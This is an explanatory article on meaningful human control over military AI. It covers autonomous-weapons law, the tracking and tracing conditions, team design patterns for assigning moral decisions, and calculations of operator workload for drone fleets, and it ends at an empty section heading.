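# Team design patterns for meaningful human control over military artificial intelligence

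## What is meaningful human control, and why is it asked of military AI?

Meaningful human control is the requirement that humans make the moral decisions in using a system, with enough time, information and understanding to make them well. A moral decision here is one that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy, directly or further down the chain of command. Firing a missile involves such a decision, and so does flying a camera drone over a village, because it reduces the villagers' privacy.

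The requirement for meaningful human control comes from the international debate about autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war, published *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement urging states to act now to preserve such control over the use of force. The same month, opposition from the US and Russia kept a UN conference from agreeing on a mandate for a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Engineers and commanders have to work out how to divide the work between people and machines so that this requirement is met. Team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of who in such a team decides what and when, are one proposed way to do this.

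### Autonomous weapons and the "loop"

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses nearly this definition in its Directive 3000.09. The directive classifies weapons mainly by what the human operator does, and much less by how sophisticated the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A fairly simple machine can therefore qualify, such as the Israeli Harpy, a small aircraft that circles for a couple of hours until it detects a given type of radar and then crashes into it.

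States discuss these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The working draft of their expert group, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, characterises them similarly and counts a weapon in the category even if a human has set the parameters of its targets beforehand. The word "select" is important because, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, the capacity to select a target separates autonomous weapons from decision-support systems (software that proposes or ranks options, such as targets, and leaves the decision to a person). It also separates them from weapons that only deliver force to a target a human has already chosen.

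Much of the debate describes human control in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for a person to choose or approve the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon goes ahead by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) adds a human before the loop, who gives the machine its instructions in advance. All these labels describe the person's position in the process but not whether the person can judge anything from there.

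### Why armed forces want autonomy at all

Van Diggelen and colleagues give four reasons why a person cannot always be at the controls of a military machine. Remote control needs a working link, and links fail underwater, underground or when an enemy jams the radio. Some missions require radio silence because a transmission could reveal the machine's position. Some events are too fast for human reactions, such as an attack on a computer network or the approach of a hypersonic missile. Finally, a swarm may contain more robots than the available operators can steer.

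These are arguments that the person cannot be reached or cannot keep up, not that the machine judges better. The last two arguments apply to a human on the loop as much as to one in it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes the resulting predicament of having to supervise systems that work at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues make a more optimistic case for military AI in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*. They expect that its capacity to process large amounts of data and react quickly can reduce risks and make operations more precise. This would favour using the technology, but it does not settle who should make the moral decisions.

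### Distinction and proportionality

The legal case for meaningful human control rests mostly on two rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, sets out both.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. A house from which enemy soldiers are shooting is a military objective. Once the soldiers have left for good, it normally becomes a civilian house again, and nobody may attack it.

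Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. For example, the rule does not forbid destroying an enemy radar truck that stands alone in a desert. If the same truck is parked against the wall of a full hospital, it is still a lawful target, but the rule may well forbid the attack.

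Autonomous weapons make both rules harder to apply because the weapon's surroundings trigger the attack, so the user does not know exactly which object it will hit, when, or where. Boulanin and colleagues divide the difficulty into three parts. First, the weapon works on technical indicators, such as a shape or a radar signal, while the rules call for value judgements that nobody can reduce to a calculation, such as weighing a destroyed radar against an injured child. Second, the facts may change after activation, as when civilians move in beside the target. Third, a person must be able to predict the weapon's effects in order to limit them.

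The weight of this burden depends partly on when an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on the weapon endangers anything in its area that fits its target profile, even before its sensors have found it. On another interpretation, the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects something. Some experts expect better technology to overcome all three difficulties, while others hold that legal duties fall on people, who must use their own judgement however good the machine becomes.

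### Where the phrase came from

The British group Article 36, which works on legal controls over weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into this debate with a paper in April 2013. It released the paper as it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini found an earlier use of the phrase in a piece on robotic warfare from 2001/2002, but they credit Article 36 with putting the idea at the centre of discussion.

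The word "meaningful" makes most sense in the context of British policy, which Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) criticised. A minister had promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence called letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors "only a small technical step", and considered it entirely legal if the controlling system applied the law properly. Article 36 saw that a promise of human control could cover almost anything. Because a human always sets some parameters of a mission, even a fully autonomous weapon would be under human control in a minimal sense.

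Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful control over each attack, with at least three elements. First, the operator and the planners need to know about the target area, why the system proposes a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects in that area. Second, a human must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful if the weapon makes a series of attacks that each need fresh consideration.

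The group also objected to the ministry's view that proportionality is a problem "difficult for a machine to solve". It argued that there is no solution for better software to find, because nobody can say at what point civilian harm outweighs military advantage. In its view, commanders have to make a moral judgement, and the law itself develops through those judgements and the arguments that follow. This claim goes further than the complaint that current machines are not good enough, and technical progress alone would not refute it.

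Amoroso and Tamburrini offer three explanations for the phrase's success. Governments can understand it without technical expertise. It is vague enough for states with different positions to share. It also lets them discuss what control people ought to have without first settling the difficult question of where automation ends and autonomy begins.

### What control is supposed to achieve

The vagueness that helped the diplomacy is a nuisance to anyone who has to design a system. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that people should first state what they want human control for. Van Diggelen and colleagues adopt Davidovic's five purposes:

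- Safety and precision: a person catches errors that would otherwise cause harm.
- Responsibility and accountability: somebody can answer for the outcome.
- Morality and dignity: a being capable of moral reasoning decides whether a human dies.
- Democratic engagement and consent: those whom a decision affects can understand it and challenge it.
- Institutional stability: people can keep their trust in the institution that uses the system.

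These purposes can require different designs. If safety is the only aim, the human belongs wherever tests show the fewest errors, which for some tasks might be well before the attack. If dignity is the aim, a human probably has to make the final decision to kill, even if this brings no measurable improvement. Institutional stability differs from both because, according to Davidovic, the mere appearance of control may sometimes serve it. Policy has been slow to adopt such distinctions. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, finds that most proposals for managing the risks of AI weapons still rely heavily on meaningful control or appropriate judgement, and calls for a careful taxonomy of the ways humans can exert control.

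### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is an influential attempt to define "meaningful". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first explain why human presence is not enough. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop but controls very little. Someone else may have real influence over a weapon without understanding what it can do. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity, so naming a responsible officer in advance does not by itself make it just to punish that officer.

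Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's solution adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour needs help sees the reason to go out but cannot act on it. A brainwashed person does respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process beyond a single mind to include the weapon, its interface and its operators, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

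The tracking condition requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between those reasons and its behaviour. The system must detect the morally relevant facts, and its behaviour must follow what the relevant people have reason to do about them. The test is how the system would behave if the circumstances were different. For example, it should detect children if they were at the target, and report none if there were none. If the people in charge changed their plans as a result, the weapon should change its behaviour too.

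A good record is therefore not enough to meet the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it was responding to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. The condition does not require perfect responsiveness, so it needs a threshold, but the theory does not provide one. The theory also does not specify whose reasons count, which could be those of a commander, a designer or a legislator. People who accept the condition can therefore still disagree about whether a given weapon meets it.

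The tracing condition requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The condition is modelled on the drunk driver, who is unfit to make decisions at the moment of the crash but is responsible for the earlier choice to drink. With a complex weapon, someone other than the person using it may have made the earlier choice.

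Both conditions are easier to see in a simple weapon, such as the one in a fictional scenario by Heijnen and colleagues. Attackers keep driving cars full of explosives at the gate of a military base in a city. The base commander has rapid-fire guns installed that can stop a light vehicle. After a guard gives orders, the guns can fire automatically inside a set zone, but the commander cannot completely keep the base's own personnel out of that zone.

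Suppose that in automatic mode the guns fire at any vehicle that exceeds a certain speed. The guard's reason for shooting is that the driver is attacking the base, and speed is usually a fair sign of that. But if an ambulance raced to the gate with a wounded soldier, the guns would fire at it too. They track speed rather than the guard's reason, much as the classifier tracked snow, so tracking fails. The base could fix this by having the guard confirm each shot, provided there is time to look. It could also put barriers and sharp bends in the road, so that hardly anyone but an attacker would reach that speed, and keep ambulances to another entrance. Neither the bends nor the second entrance would solve the problem of colleagues on foot in the zone.

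Tracing requires at least one person who knows how the guns behave in automatic mode and accepts that they will answer for the result. A guard with two seconds' warning and no training on the guns does not meet the first condition. The commander who approved the guns might meet both, after learning their limits. Suppose, though, that only the manufacturer's engineers know about the ambulance problem. They assume the commander will deal with it, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the guns. No one person then has both the knowledge and the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap, and it can arise without anyone intending misuse.

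Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Another scholar argued that commanders who follow existing NATO targeting procedures keep sufficient control, even with no operator involved in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between these two. They agree that a human can have control without being close to the attack in time or space, but they doubt that present procedures are enough, because requiring generals to assess such a weapon before using it does not make them able to do so. A general would have to weigh, among other things, whether the weapon could comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, how well its software resists tampering and how well its operators are trained.

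They also accept the uncomfortable consequence that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and gets the intended result, satisfies both conditions. The weapon was under meaningful human control, and the commander is guilty. On this view, control is necessary for the acceptable use of such weapons but not sufficient.

### Control as a relation

In the gate example, the guns are the same before and after the base rebuilds the road, but they come close to responding to the right reasons only afterwards. Many writers therefore treat control as a relation between people, a machine and a context, rather than as a feature of the machine. Boulanin and colleagues apply this idea by recommending a combination of three kinds of measure. Some restrict the weapon's use, for instance its target types, area and running time. Others act on the environment, for example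 by keeping civilians away during the operation. The rest concern the interaction between human and machine, such as the ability to supervise the weapon and intervene.

Guns and missiles that defend ships against incoming missiles are an old example of weapons whose operators do not pick each target. Article 36 reports that the argument for their lawful use depends on the operator understanding how the sensor works and controlling where and for how long the system is switched on. The argument fails if either condition is missing, for example if the system is left running unattended beside a busy civilian air route, even though the weapon itself has not changed.

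The Harpy is a similar case. Its flying time is limited, so the user has to predict the situation only about two hours ahead, and its makers did not design it for highly unpredictable places such as cities. Van Diggelen and colleagues judge that its user can exercise meaningful control within those limits, if the user has foreseen the situation correctly. They would not say the same of a Harpy over a city. More generally, they think control varies with the setting and with the abilities of the people and machines available.

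## What is a team design pattern, and how does it assign moral decisions?

A team design pattern describes who decides what and how tasks and authority pass between people and machines. The idea of a design pattern comes from architecture, where Christopher Alexander proposed that buildings and towns are collections of recurring patterns that practitioners can write down and share. Software engineers adopted the idea in the 1990s. In 2019 Jurriaan van Diggelen, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, and Matthew Johnson applied it to teams of people and intelligent machines and designed a graphical language for drawing such teams.

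In *Meaningful Human Control*, a talk at a NATO seminar, Van Diggelen (2019) set four requirements for this language. It should be simple enough for people from different professions to discuss, general enough to cover many kinds of teamwork, descriptive enough to compare solutions, and structured enough for engineers to turn a drawing into a formal specification.

### What a pattern records

In the diagrams, people and machines lift blocks that stand for work. Direct work, such as searching an area, brings the team closer to its goal. Indirect work, such as standing by, supervising or handing over a task, helps the team do direct work better. An arrow between two drawings shows that the division of work changes over time, and a dashed arrow shows who starts the change.

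According to *Teaming up with information agents* (van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht, 2021), designers often overlook the indirect work. A team goes through a handover phase between manual and autonomous operation. Even when the machine is highly autonomous, the human gives some attention to monitoring it, to be ready to take over.

A pattern also has a written form. In the 2019 talk, van Diggelen wrote one out for teleoperation, in which a person steers a machine from a distance. The pattern applies when the machine has little autonomy and skilled operators are available. Its benefit is a clear single point of control, and its drawback is a heavy workload for the operator. The specification also includes a number for each party's engagement in steering, 1.0 for the human and 0.1 for the machine.

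A year later, *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) extended team design patterns to moral decisions, treating moral decision-making as teamwork with several parts. Someone has to notice that a situation is morally sensitive (moral supervision), and someone has to make the decision, for which they may first need an explanation of what is at stake. If a machine is to help, people may also have to make their values explicit and transfer them to it. Different team members can do these jobs, and the division can change during a mission.

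Van der Waa and colleagues list requirements, advantages and disadvantages for each of their four patterns. The simplest pattern requires a human who can foresee morally sensitive decisions in time and understand their implications, and a machine that can halt and resume its work at any moment.

The pattern does not specify how many machines one person can watch or how long a handover may take. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), the TNO chapter that proposes the ten task-allocation patterns TDP1 to TDP10, stresses that patterns support meaningful human control but do not guarantee it. The team or the organisation above it has to create the right conditions, for instance by making sure handovers surprise nobody. A pattern does not settle legal responsibility either.

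Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, describe team design patterns as generic, reusable and proven solutions. The moral patterns have less support than "proven" suggests. Van der Waa and colleagues offered theirs as illustrations and left evaluation to future research, and the case study in the TNO chapter did not commit to any of its ten patterns. Van Stijn, Neerincx and colleagues, in *Team Design Patterns for Moral Decisions in Hybrid Intelligent Systems*, asked 20 researchers and developers at TNO about patterns for reducing bias in a medical system, and concluded that people from different disciplines could use them. This is evidence that designers understand the diagrams, but not that a team following a pattern stays in control.

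Patterns drawn from practice might better deserve to be called patterns. Van Zoelen, Mioch and colleagues (2023) worked toward this by extracting general patterns from four concrete applications. But van Diggelen named a shared library of patterns as a goal in 2019, and Verhagen and colleagues were still calling for one in 2025.

### The four basic patterns

In the TNO chapter's diagrams, a red block with an exclamation mark stands for a moral task and a blue block for any other task. Human figures are round and machine figures are angular. The human figure has a heart, representing the emotions and intuition that people bring to a decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that machines lack the evolutionary background for this and cannot appreciate the emotional impact of a decision, so the machine figure has no heart and never performs a moral task alone.

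In TDP1, a machine performs a non-moral task, such as finding its way across a field. In TDP2, a human performs a moral task. In TDP3, a human and a machine perform a moral task together. For example, an officer chooses between courses of action while a decision-support system predicts the risks and estimates the collateral damage. The officer may follow the software blindly or ignore it, and the chapter suggests that explaining its output could help prevent both. In TDP4, a machine performs non-moral tasks while a human monitors whether it avoids morally sensitive ones. This pattern is incomplete by itself because someone still has to decide what happens when a moral question comes up.

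Sorting tasks into red and blue is harder than it looks in the diagrams, because a task's moral effects may come only further down the chain of command. Software that labels contacts as friendly or hostile does not use force itself, but a commander may later use force because of the label, so classifying that software under TDP1 would be a mistake.

### Takeover when a moral question appears

The other six patterns are easiest to compare through the chapter's main example. A drone is surveying an area at low altitude, as the operation plan prescribes, and unexpectedly finds civilians there. Staying low intrudes on their privacy, but climbing makes the inspection less thorough, so the drone may miss something.

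TDP5 combines monitoring with takeover. The operator watches what the drone sees, notices the civilians, takes over and decides on the altitude. The machine needs no moral abilities, but the operator must be available, follow the mission closely enough to step in and recognise the moral question in time.

The weak point is the operator's attention. An operator loses track of what each drone is doing when there are many to watch, and gets drowsy or distracted when there is too little to do. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that when the human misses a moral decision, the machine makes it implicitly, in this example by continuing to fly low over the civilians.

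The operator may then take the blame for a decision they had no fair chance to make. The TNO chapter illustrates this with an autonomous car that unexpectedly hands a difficult traffic situation to its driver. The driver never really had control but becomes the scapegoat for a faulty design.

One way to reduce the operator's workload is to have them watch only for moral questions and have the machine explain the situation when they take over. Van der Waa and colleagues give the example of a surgical robot. A doctor interrupts the robot to treat a complication, and the robot warns that the treatment could reduce the patient's quality of life in a way the patient has said they do not want. The doctor can then weigh this instead of acting on instinct. But the explanation also determines what the doctor considers, and can unintentionally bias the decision.

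TDP10 goes further and has the machine recognise moral sensitivity, while the human still makes the decision. The operator can do other work until the drone detects the civilians and raises the alarm. In the closest pattern by van der Waa and colleagues, the machine then hands over the task, explains the moral context and helps the human decide. The operator must be reachable and able to understand an unfamiliar situation quickly. If the handover takes too long, the drone may have passed over the civilians before the operator decides.

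A missed alarm in TDP10 is more serious than a missed observation in TDP5 because nobody else is looking. Van Stijn and colleagues found the same weakness in a medical design. In that design, a program checks its own diagnoses and calls for a change if, for example, they are over 10% less accurate for one ethnic group, but it can miss any problem its preset limits do not cover. Likewise, a drone that can recognise people might fly low over an empty graveyard without alerting anyone.

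The chapter calls TDP10 a light form of moral agency. The machine still makes an important decision, because it determines whether the human gets to decide. Van der Waa and colleagues count this kind of supervision as moral work because it includes judging whether a moral aspect is significant enough to need attention.

### Deciding before the mission

In TDP6, the human makes the moral decision during preparation and the machine does the rest during the operation. In the drone example, before take-off the human forbids low flight over civilians, and the drone climbs when it detects them. This is prior control, which gives people more time to think and needs neither a radio link nor an attentive operator at the critical moment.

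The drawback of deciding in advance is that people know less about the situation. A ban on low flight makes sense when villagers are going about their day, but if the people below were wounded and waving for help, the drone would still follow the order and climb away from them. In a later paper, van Diggelen and colleagues describe a drone whose route avoids a village's sacred buildings. It then meets a funeral procession, for which it has no instructions. They consider this a failure of human foresight that could cause a loss of control.

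TDP6 also depends on the machine getting a supposedly non-moral task right. The drone must recognise civilians to obey the rule about them. If it mistakes farmers for soldiers, it stays low, and no one is watching to correct it.

TDP7 is a variant in which several people exercise prior control. A commander might plan the mission, and a briefing officer might make the instructions more precise when new information arrives. This can fill gaps in the first plan, but it can also make it difficult to hold any one person responsible for the result, which ethicists call the problem of many hands.

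TDP8 adds a second human decision just before the machine carries out the earlier one. The ban on low flight still applies, but when the civilians appear, the operator can look at the scene and confirm or change the altitude. The operator could therefore make an exception for the wounded people. The TNO chapter generally favours this mix, with people making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and using real-time control for last-minute adjustments.

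The operator in TDP8 needs foresight before the mission, as well as time and situation awareness during it. The pattern also requires a working communication link, so it is of little use for a machine that is underwater or being jammed. If the link fails, the drone falls back on its prior instructions, with all the gaps of TDP6. The operator may also treat the last check as a formality because the decision seems to have been made already.

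Van Diggelen and colleagues add that TDP8 may protect people from "sniper's syndrome", the distress that drone pilots often experience after killing from long range. It is not obvious why it would, since someone who confirms a strike on a screen seems closer to the killing than someone who gave instructions the day before.

All ten patterns show who performs which task. The five control patterns (P1 to P5) in van Diggelen's later paper start from what the human has to know to stay in control.

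### Making a moral decision and carrying it out

Prior control counts as human control only if a machine can act on a moral decision without making a moral decision itself. The TNO chapter's rule is therefore that machines may carry out moral decisions humans have already made, but may not make their own. It tests this rule on three naval weapons.

The first is a guided torpedo. Few people would say that the torpedo makes a moral decision when it hits its target. Humans made that decision when they launched it from the ship, and the torpedo carries it out.

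The second is a naval mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain kind of ship. Somebody chose that sound, so the explosion still results from a human decision. But that person did not know which ship would come or in what circumstances. The ship might by then be carrying survivors from another wreck, which would hardly change its sound.

The third is an uncrewed vessel with orders to neutralise any contact that it classifies as a threat. A threat has no fixed sound or shape. Whether an approaching boat is a threat depends on its crew's intentions, which the vessel has to infer from the boat's behaviour. The software therefore determines much of what the order means in practice.

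Van Diggelen and colleagues conclude that carrying out a moral decision and making one lie on a spectrum, with no clear boundary between them. Experts have to judge whether the machine has some freedom in interpreting its commands. A strict reading of the rule would not help them much, because it also excludes any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of the decision. The mine arguably fails that test, and perhaps so does even a torpedo that corrects its own course.

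A more useful test may be whether the person who gave the order could have said in advance which objects it covered. For the torpedo, they could have. For the mine, they could have specified only the type of ship. For the vessel, they probably could not have, unless the order defined a threat precisely, for example as any boat that approaches above a certain speed after a warning. With such an order, the human would make the decision and the vessel would only carry it out. It could still be a bad decision, because the vessel would have the same flaw as the guns at the gate of the military base, which responded to speed and would have fired at an ambulance.

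Silence is another difficulty. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) develops a pattern for a fleet of uncrewed naval vessels on a surveillance mission. The system gathers and interprets information, then proposes ranked actions with reasons. It carries out routine manoeuvres automatically but needs human approval for safety-critical or escalatory actions. So far, this fits the TNO chapter's rule well.

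In the detailed interaction design, however, the system may carry out such an action after explicit approval or after a visible veto countdown ends. If the operator is busy with another vessel and doesn't answer, the system treats the silence as approval. It is hard to say that a human made this decision unless the operator saw the proposal and chose to let it pass. The design is still a concept, and it seems easy to change it so that silence counts as refusal for these actions. But that would make the system slower to act, and the countdown may be there to deal with fast threats.

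### Artificial moral agents

TDP9 does not require a human to make the moral decision. Its artificial moral agent is a machine that makes moral decisions by itself, using a computational model of morality. The diagram shows this machine with a heart too, but an angular one. In this pattern, the surveillance drone would decide how high to fly over the civilians without a prior briefing or a call to the operator.

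A widely used classification by the philosopher James Moor distinguishes implicit from explicit ethical agents. As *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* summarises it, an implicit agent has constraints that keep its actions within moral standards, while an explicit one can justify largely autonomous actions. The drone in TDP6 is roughly an implicit agent, but the one in TDP9 would have to be explicit. Moor reserves a further category, the full ethical agent, for beings with human-like capacities such as free will and self-consciousness.

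*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) examines the usual arguments for building such machines. Supporters expect them to prevent harm, earn public trust and prevent immoral use. Some also think machines would reason about morality better than people do, or that building them would teach us about human morality. The argument from harm is probably the most relevant to military use, since a machine that has lost contact may face a moral question whether or not anyone has prepared it for one.

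Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could be a moral agent. On the traditional view, moral agency requires features such as consciousness or the capacity to bear responsibility. Functionalists ask only whether the machine can do what a moral agent does. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) takes a functionalist position, arguing that nobody needs to establish that a machine has genuine moral understanding before putting it to use. It holds that reliable behaviour, openness to correction and public trust matter instead, along with adequate safeguards.

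Critics reply that good behaviour is only part of morality. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* draws on virtue ethics, which holds that a virtuous person must also act for the right reasons. Machines lack the kind of experience this requires, even if they act as a person would. The TNO chapter raises a similar concern that a machine without grief, fear or regret may offer only a shallow simulation of morality.

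Language models have made this dispute more pressing in practice. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws on a distinction between moral performance, producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, producing them for morally appropriate reasons. A model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that these models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. A drone with such a model might perform well in every test and then behave differently in a village that resembles none of them, so even functionalists, who care only about reliability, have reason to worry.

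Some people consider artificial moral agents incompatible with meaningful human control, because a machine makes the moral decisions. Van Diggelen and colleagues reply that if all the values in the machine's moral model come from humans, one might argue that humans indirectly control its decisions. Instilling values would then be a form of prior control, and for highly capable machines in complex settings it might be the only feasible one. They add that such systems would need even more thorough evaluation than the others.

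Van der Waa and colleagues describe a controlled process for putting people's values into the machine, which the team would repeat from time to time because values change. Investigators could then trace each decision back to that process. In 2020 they judged the pattern impossible to implement effectively with the technology of the time. They also warned that it may never be possible to capture human values adequately, a problem that a more capable machine would not necessarily solve.

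Even if the reply worked, it would stretch the idea of prior control a long way. In TDP6, a human decides that the drone must not fly low over civilians. In TDP9, humans tell the drone that privacy and safety matter, and the drone decides which matters more over a particular village. By the chapter's own rule, the drone then seems to be making a moral decision. If supplying the values were enough for prior control, the vessel that classifies threats would also count as being under it, since people chose its criteria. The reply is more convincing about responsibility, because someone who instilled the values might still be answerable for the outcome if they understood how the machine was likely to apply them.

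## How can people control a machine while it is acting?

The most direct alternative to giving a machine moral values is real-time control, in which a person directs the machine when a moral question arises. The first two control patterns by van Diggelen and colleagues both use real-time control, with one operator in charge in P1 and a team in P2.

### One operator (P1)

P1 is a loop that begins with situation awareness, the operator's accurate understanding of what the machine and its surroundings are doing now. The operator uses this understanding to decide what the machine should do and instructs it, and the machine carries out the instruction exactly and at once. The operator then observes how the action changed the situation, and the loop repeats. Steering by remote control fits this pattern, and so does supervising a machine that mostly runs by itself, as long as the operator can intervene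 with immediate effect. The machine can also be a swarm if the operator can treat it as a single system.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of situation awareness: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean and anticipating what they will do next. The theory does not always define which elements are relevant. A drone operator could know the wind, the battery level and the position of everyone below without considering how the flight affects them. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore count legal and moral facts as part of the situation. They draw on the psychologist James Rest, whose account of moral awareness includes recognizing which actions are possible, whom each would affect and how those people would regard the effects. Even with good controls, an operator cannot act on a fact they have missed.

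One example is a small reconnaissance drone such as the Black Hornet, which one soldier can operate on the move. Suppose the soldier sends it to look into a walled courtyard. Ordinary situation awareness covers where the drone is and what its camera shows. Extended situation awareness also includes knowing that the courtyard belongs to a home, that a family is using it, and that the drone could get much of the same information from the road. The interface has to give the soldier these facts and suitable options, such as flying the drone higher or turning its camera away.

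In a trial reported in the TNO chapter, eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual-reality mission with dog-shaped robots. Participants told van Diggelen and colleagues that not knowing what a robot was doing out of sight weakened their sense of control. Some also said that meaningful human control should not require them to approve many of the robot's activities, because that would increase their workload. These two complaints conflict, because giving soldiers more information takes up their attention, just as asking for more approvals does. The trial was small and early, and it measured how much control people felt they had.

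### How many machines can one person control?

In an invented example, each drone raises a moral question every 90 seconds, such as whether to keep filming a house where it has found people. The operator needs 40 seconds to assess the scene and decide. Two drones take up 80 of every 90 seconds and three would need 120, so one operator can properly handle at most two.

Engineers call this limit fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) calculates it by adding the time a robot can go without attention to the time an interaction takes, then dividing the sum by the interaction time. Here a drone can go 50 seconds without attention between decisions and an interaction takes 40 seconds, so the limit is (50 + 40) / 40 = 2.25, or two whole drones.

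One operator can barely handle two drones. If both send a question at the same moment, one question waits 40 seconds before the operator looks at it. In that time, the drone that sent it flies 400 metres at 10 metres per second and may have passed the house.

With a third drone, the operator falls 30 seconds further behind in every 90-second round and is five minutes behind after 15 minutes. A conscientious operator would probably try to keep up by deciding in 30 seconds instead of 40. A human would still answer every question, so this would look like human control from outside, but each decision would get a quarter less time than it needs.

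Real fleets can be larger. Xu and colleagues had six experienced pilots supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots kept their situation awareness with five to ten drones, but with more they mostly reacted to problems. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies from a US military research programme in which one person supervised 100 robots, though the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. These figures are consistent with the illustration, because a drone on a planned route around a building seldom needs a decision. Fan-out depends on how often questions arise and how long they take to answer, so a figure from one task is of little use for predicting another.

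Design can change how much of an operator's time each machine takes up and how long its requests wait. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* points out that a single command to many robots reduces the time each one takes up. This helps with moral decisions only when all the robots face the same question. An operator can order ten drones to climb with one command, but has to judge ten different houses separately. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared interfaces for helping automated vehicles that had stopped at road works. Waits grew with the number of requests, but at every level they were shortest when the operator planned a path for the vehicle and longest when the operator guided its trajectory.

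The other remedy is to add operators. Two people who split the drones and never need to talk can handle four. But the family that leaves one drone's view may walk into another's, so suppose that after each decision the operator briefs all colleagues together for 10 seconds. The briefing takes 10 seconds of the speaker's time and 10 seconds of each listener's.

| Operators | Attention available in 90 seconds | Attention used per decision | Drones the team can handle |
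|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 seconds | 40 seconds | 2 |
| 2 | 180 seconds | 60 seconds | 3 |
| 3 | 270 seconds | 70 seconds | 3 |
| 4 | 360 seconds | 80 seconds | 4 |

The second operator lets the team handle one more drone instead of two more. The third doesn't increase the number, but gives the team some spare capacity when several questions arrive at once. Shorter briefings would let the team handle more drones, but each operator would then know less about what the others have seen. Adding operators also doesn't make any single decision faster, so a person who needs 40 seconds to decide will still be too late for an event that lasts 20.

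### A team as the controller (P2)

In P2, a team takes the operator's place in the loop and controls the machine jointly. The team needs distributed situation awareness, which means each member may know only part of the situation, but the team as a whole must know all of it. Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate P2 with the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone that can stay in the air for many hours.

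According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020), the pilot flies the aircraft and commands the mission, while the sensor operator runs its sensors and weapons. A mission coordinator joins them when required. Van Diggelen and colleagues also include an intelligence analyst, who helps interpret the images. A separate crew near the battlefield handles take-off and landing, and the main crew flies the rest of the mission from the United States by satellite.

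Each person involved in a strike has different information. The pilot knows where the aircraft is and what it can do next. The sensor operator knows what the camera is pointing at and what it has just stopped showing. The coordinator knows the purpose of the mission, and the analyst may recognise that a small figure beside a car is a child. Whoever can stop the strike needs to know about the child before it happens, and how certain the analyst is.

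Van Diggelen and colleagues credit several features of the Reaper drone with letting its crew keep a shared picture of the situation. The operators are well trained. The pilot and sensor operator sit together and can talk to the coordinator and analyst remotely. High-resolution video lets them check for civilians near a target, and the satellite link is secure and reliable enough for real-time control. These reasons are plausible, but they did not test whether crews actually keep a shared picture.

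### How crews lose the shared picture

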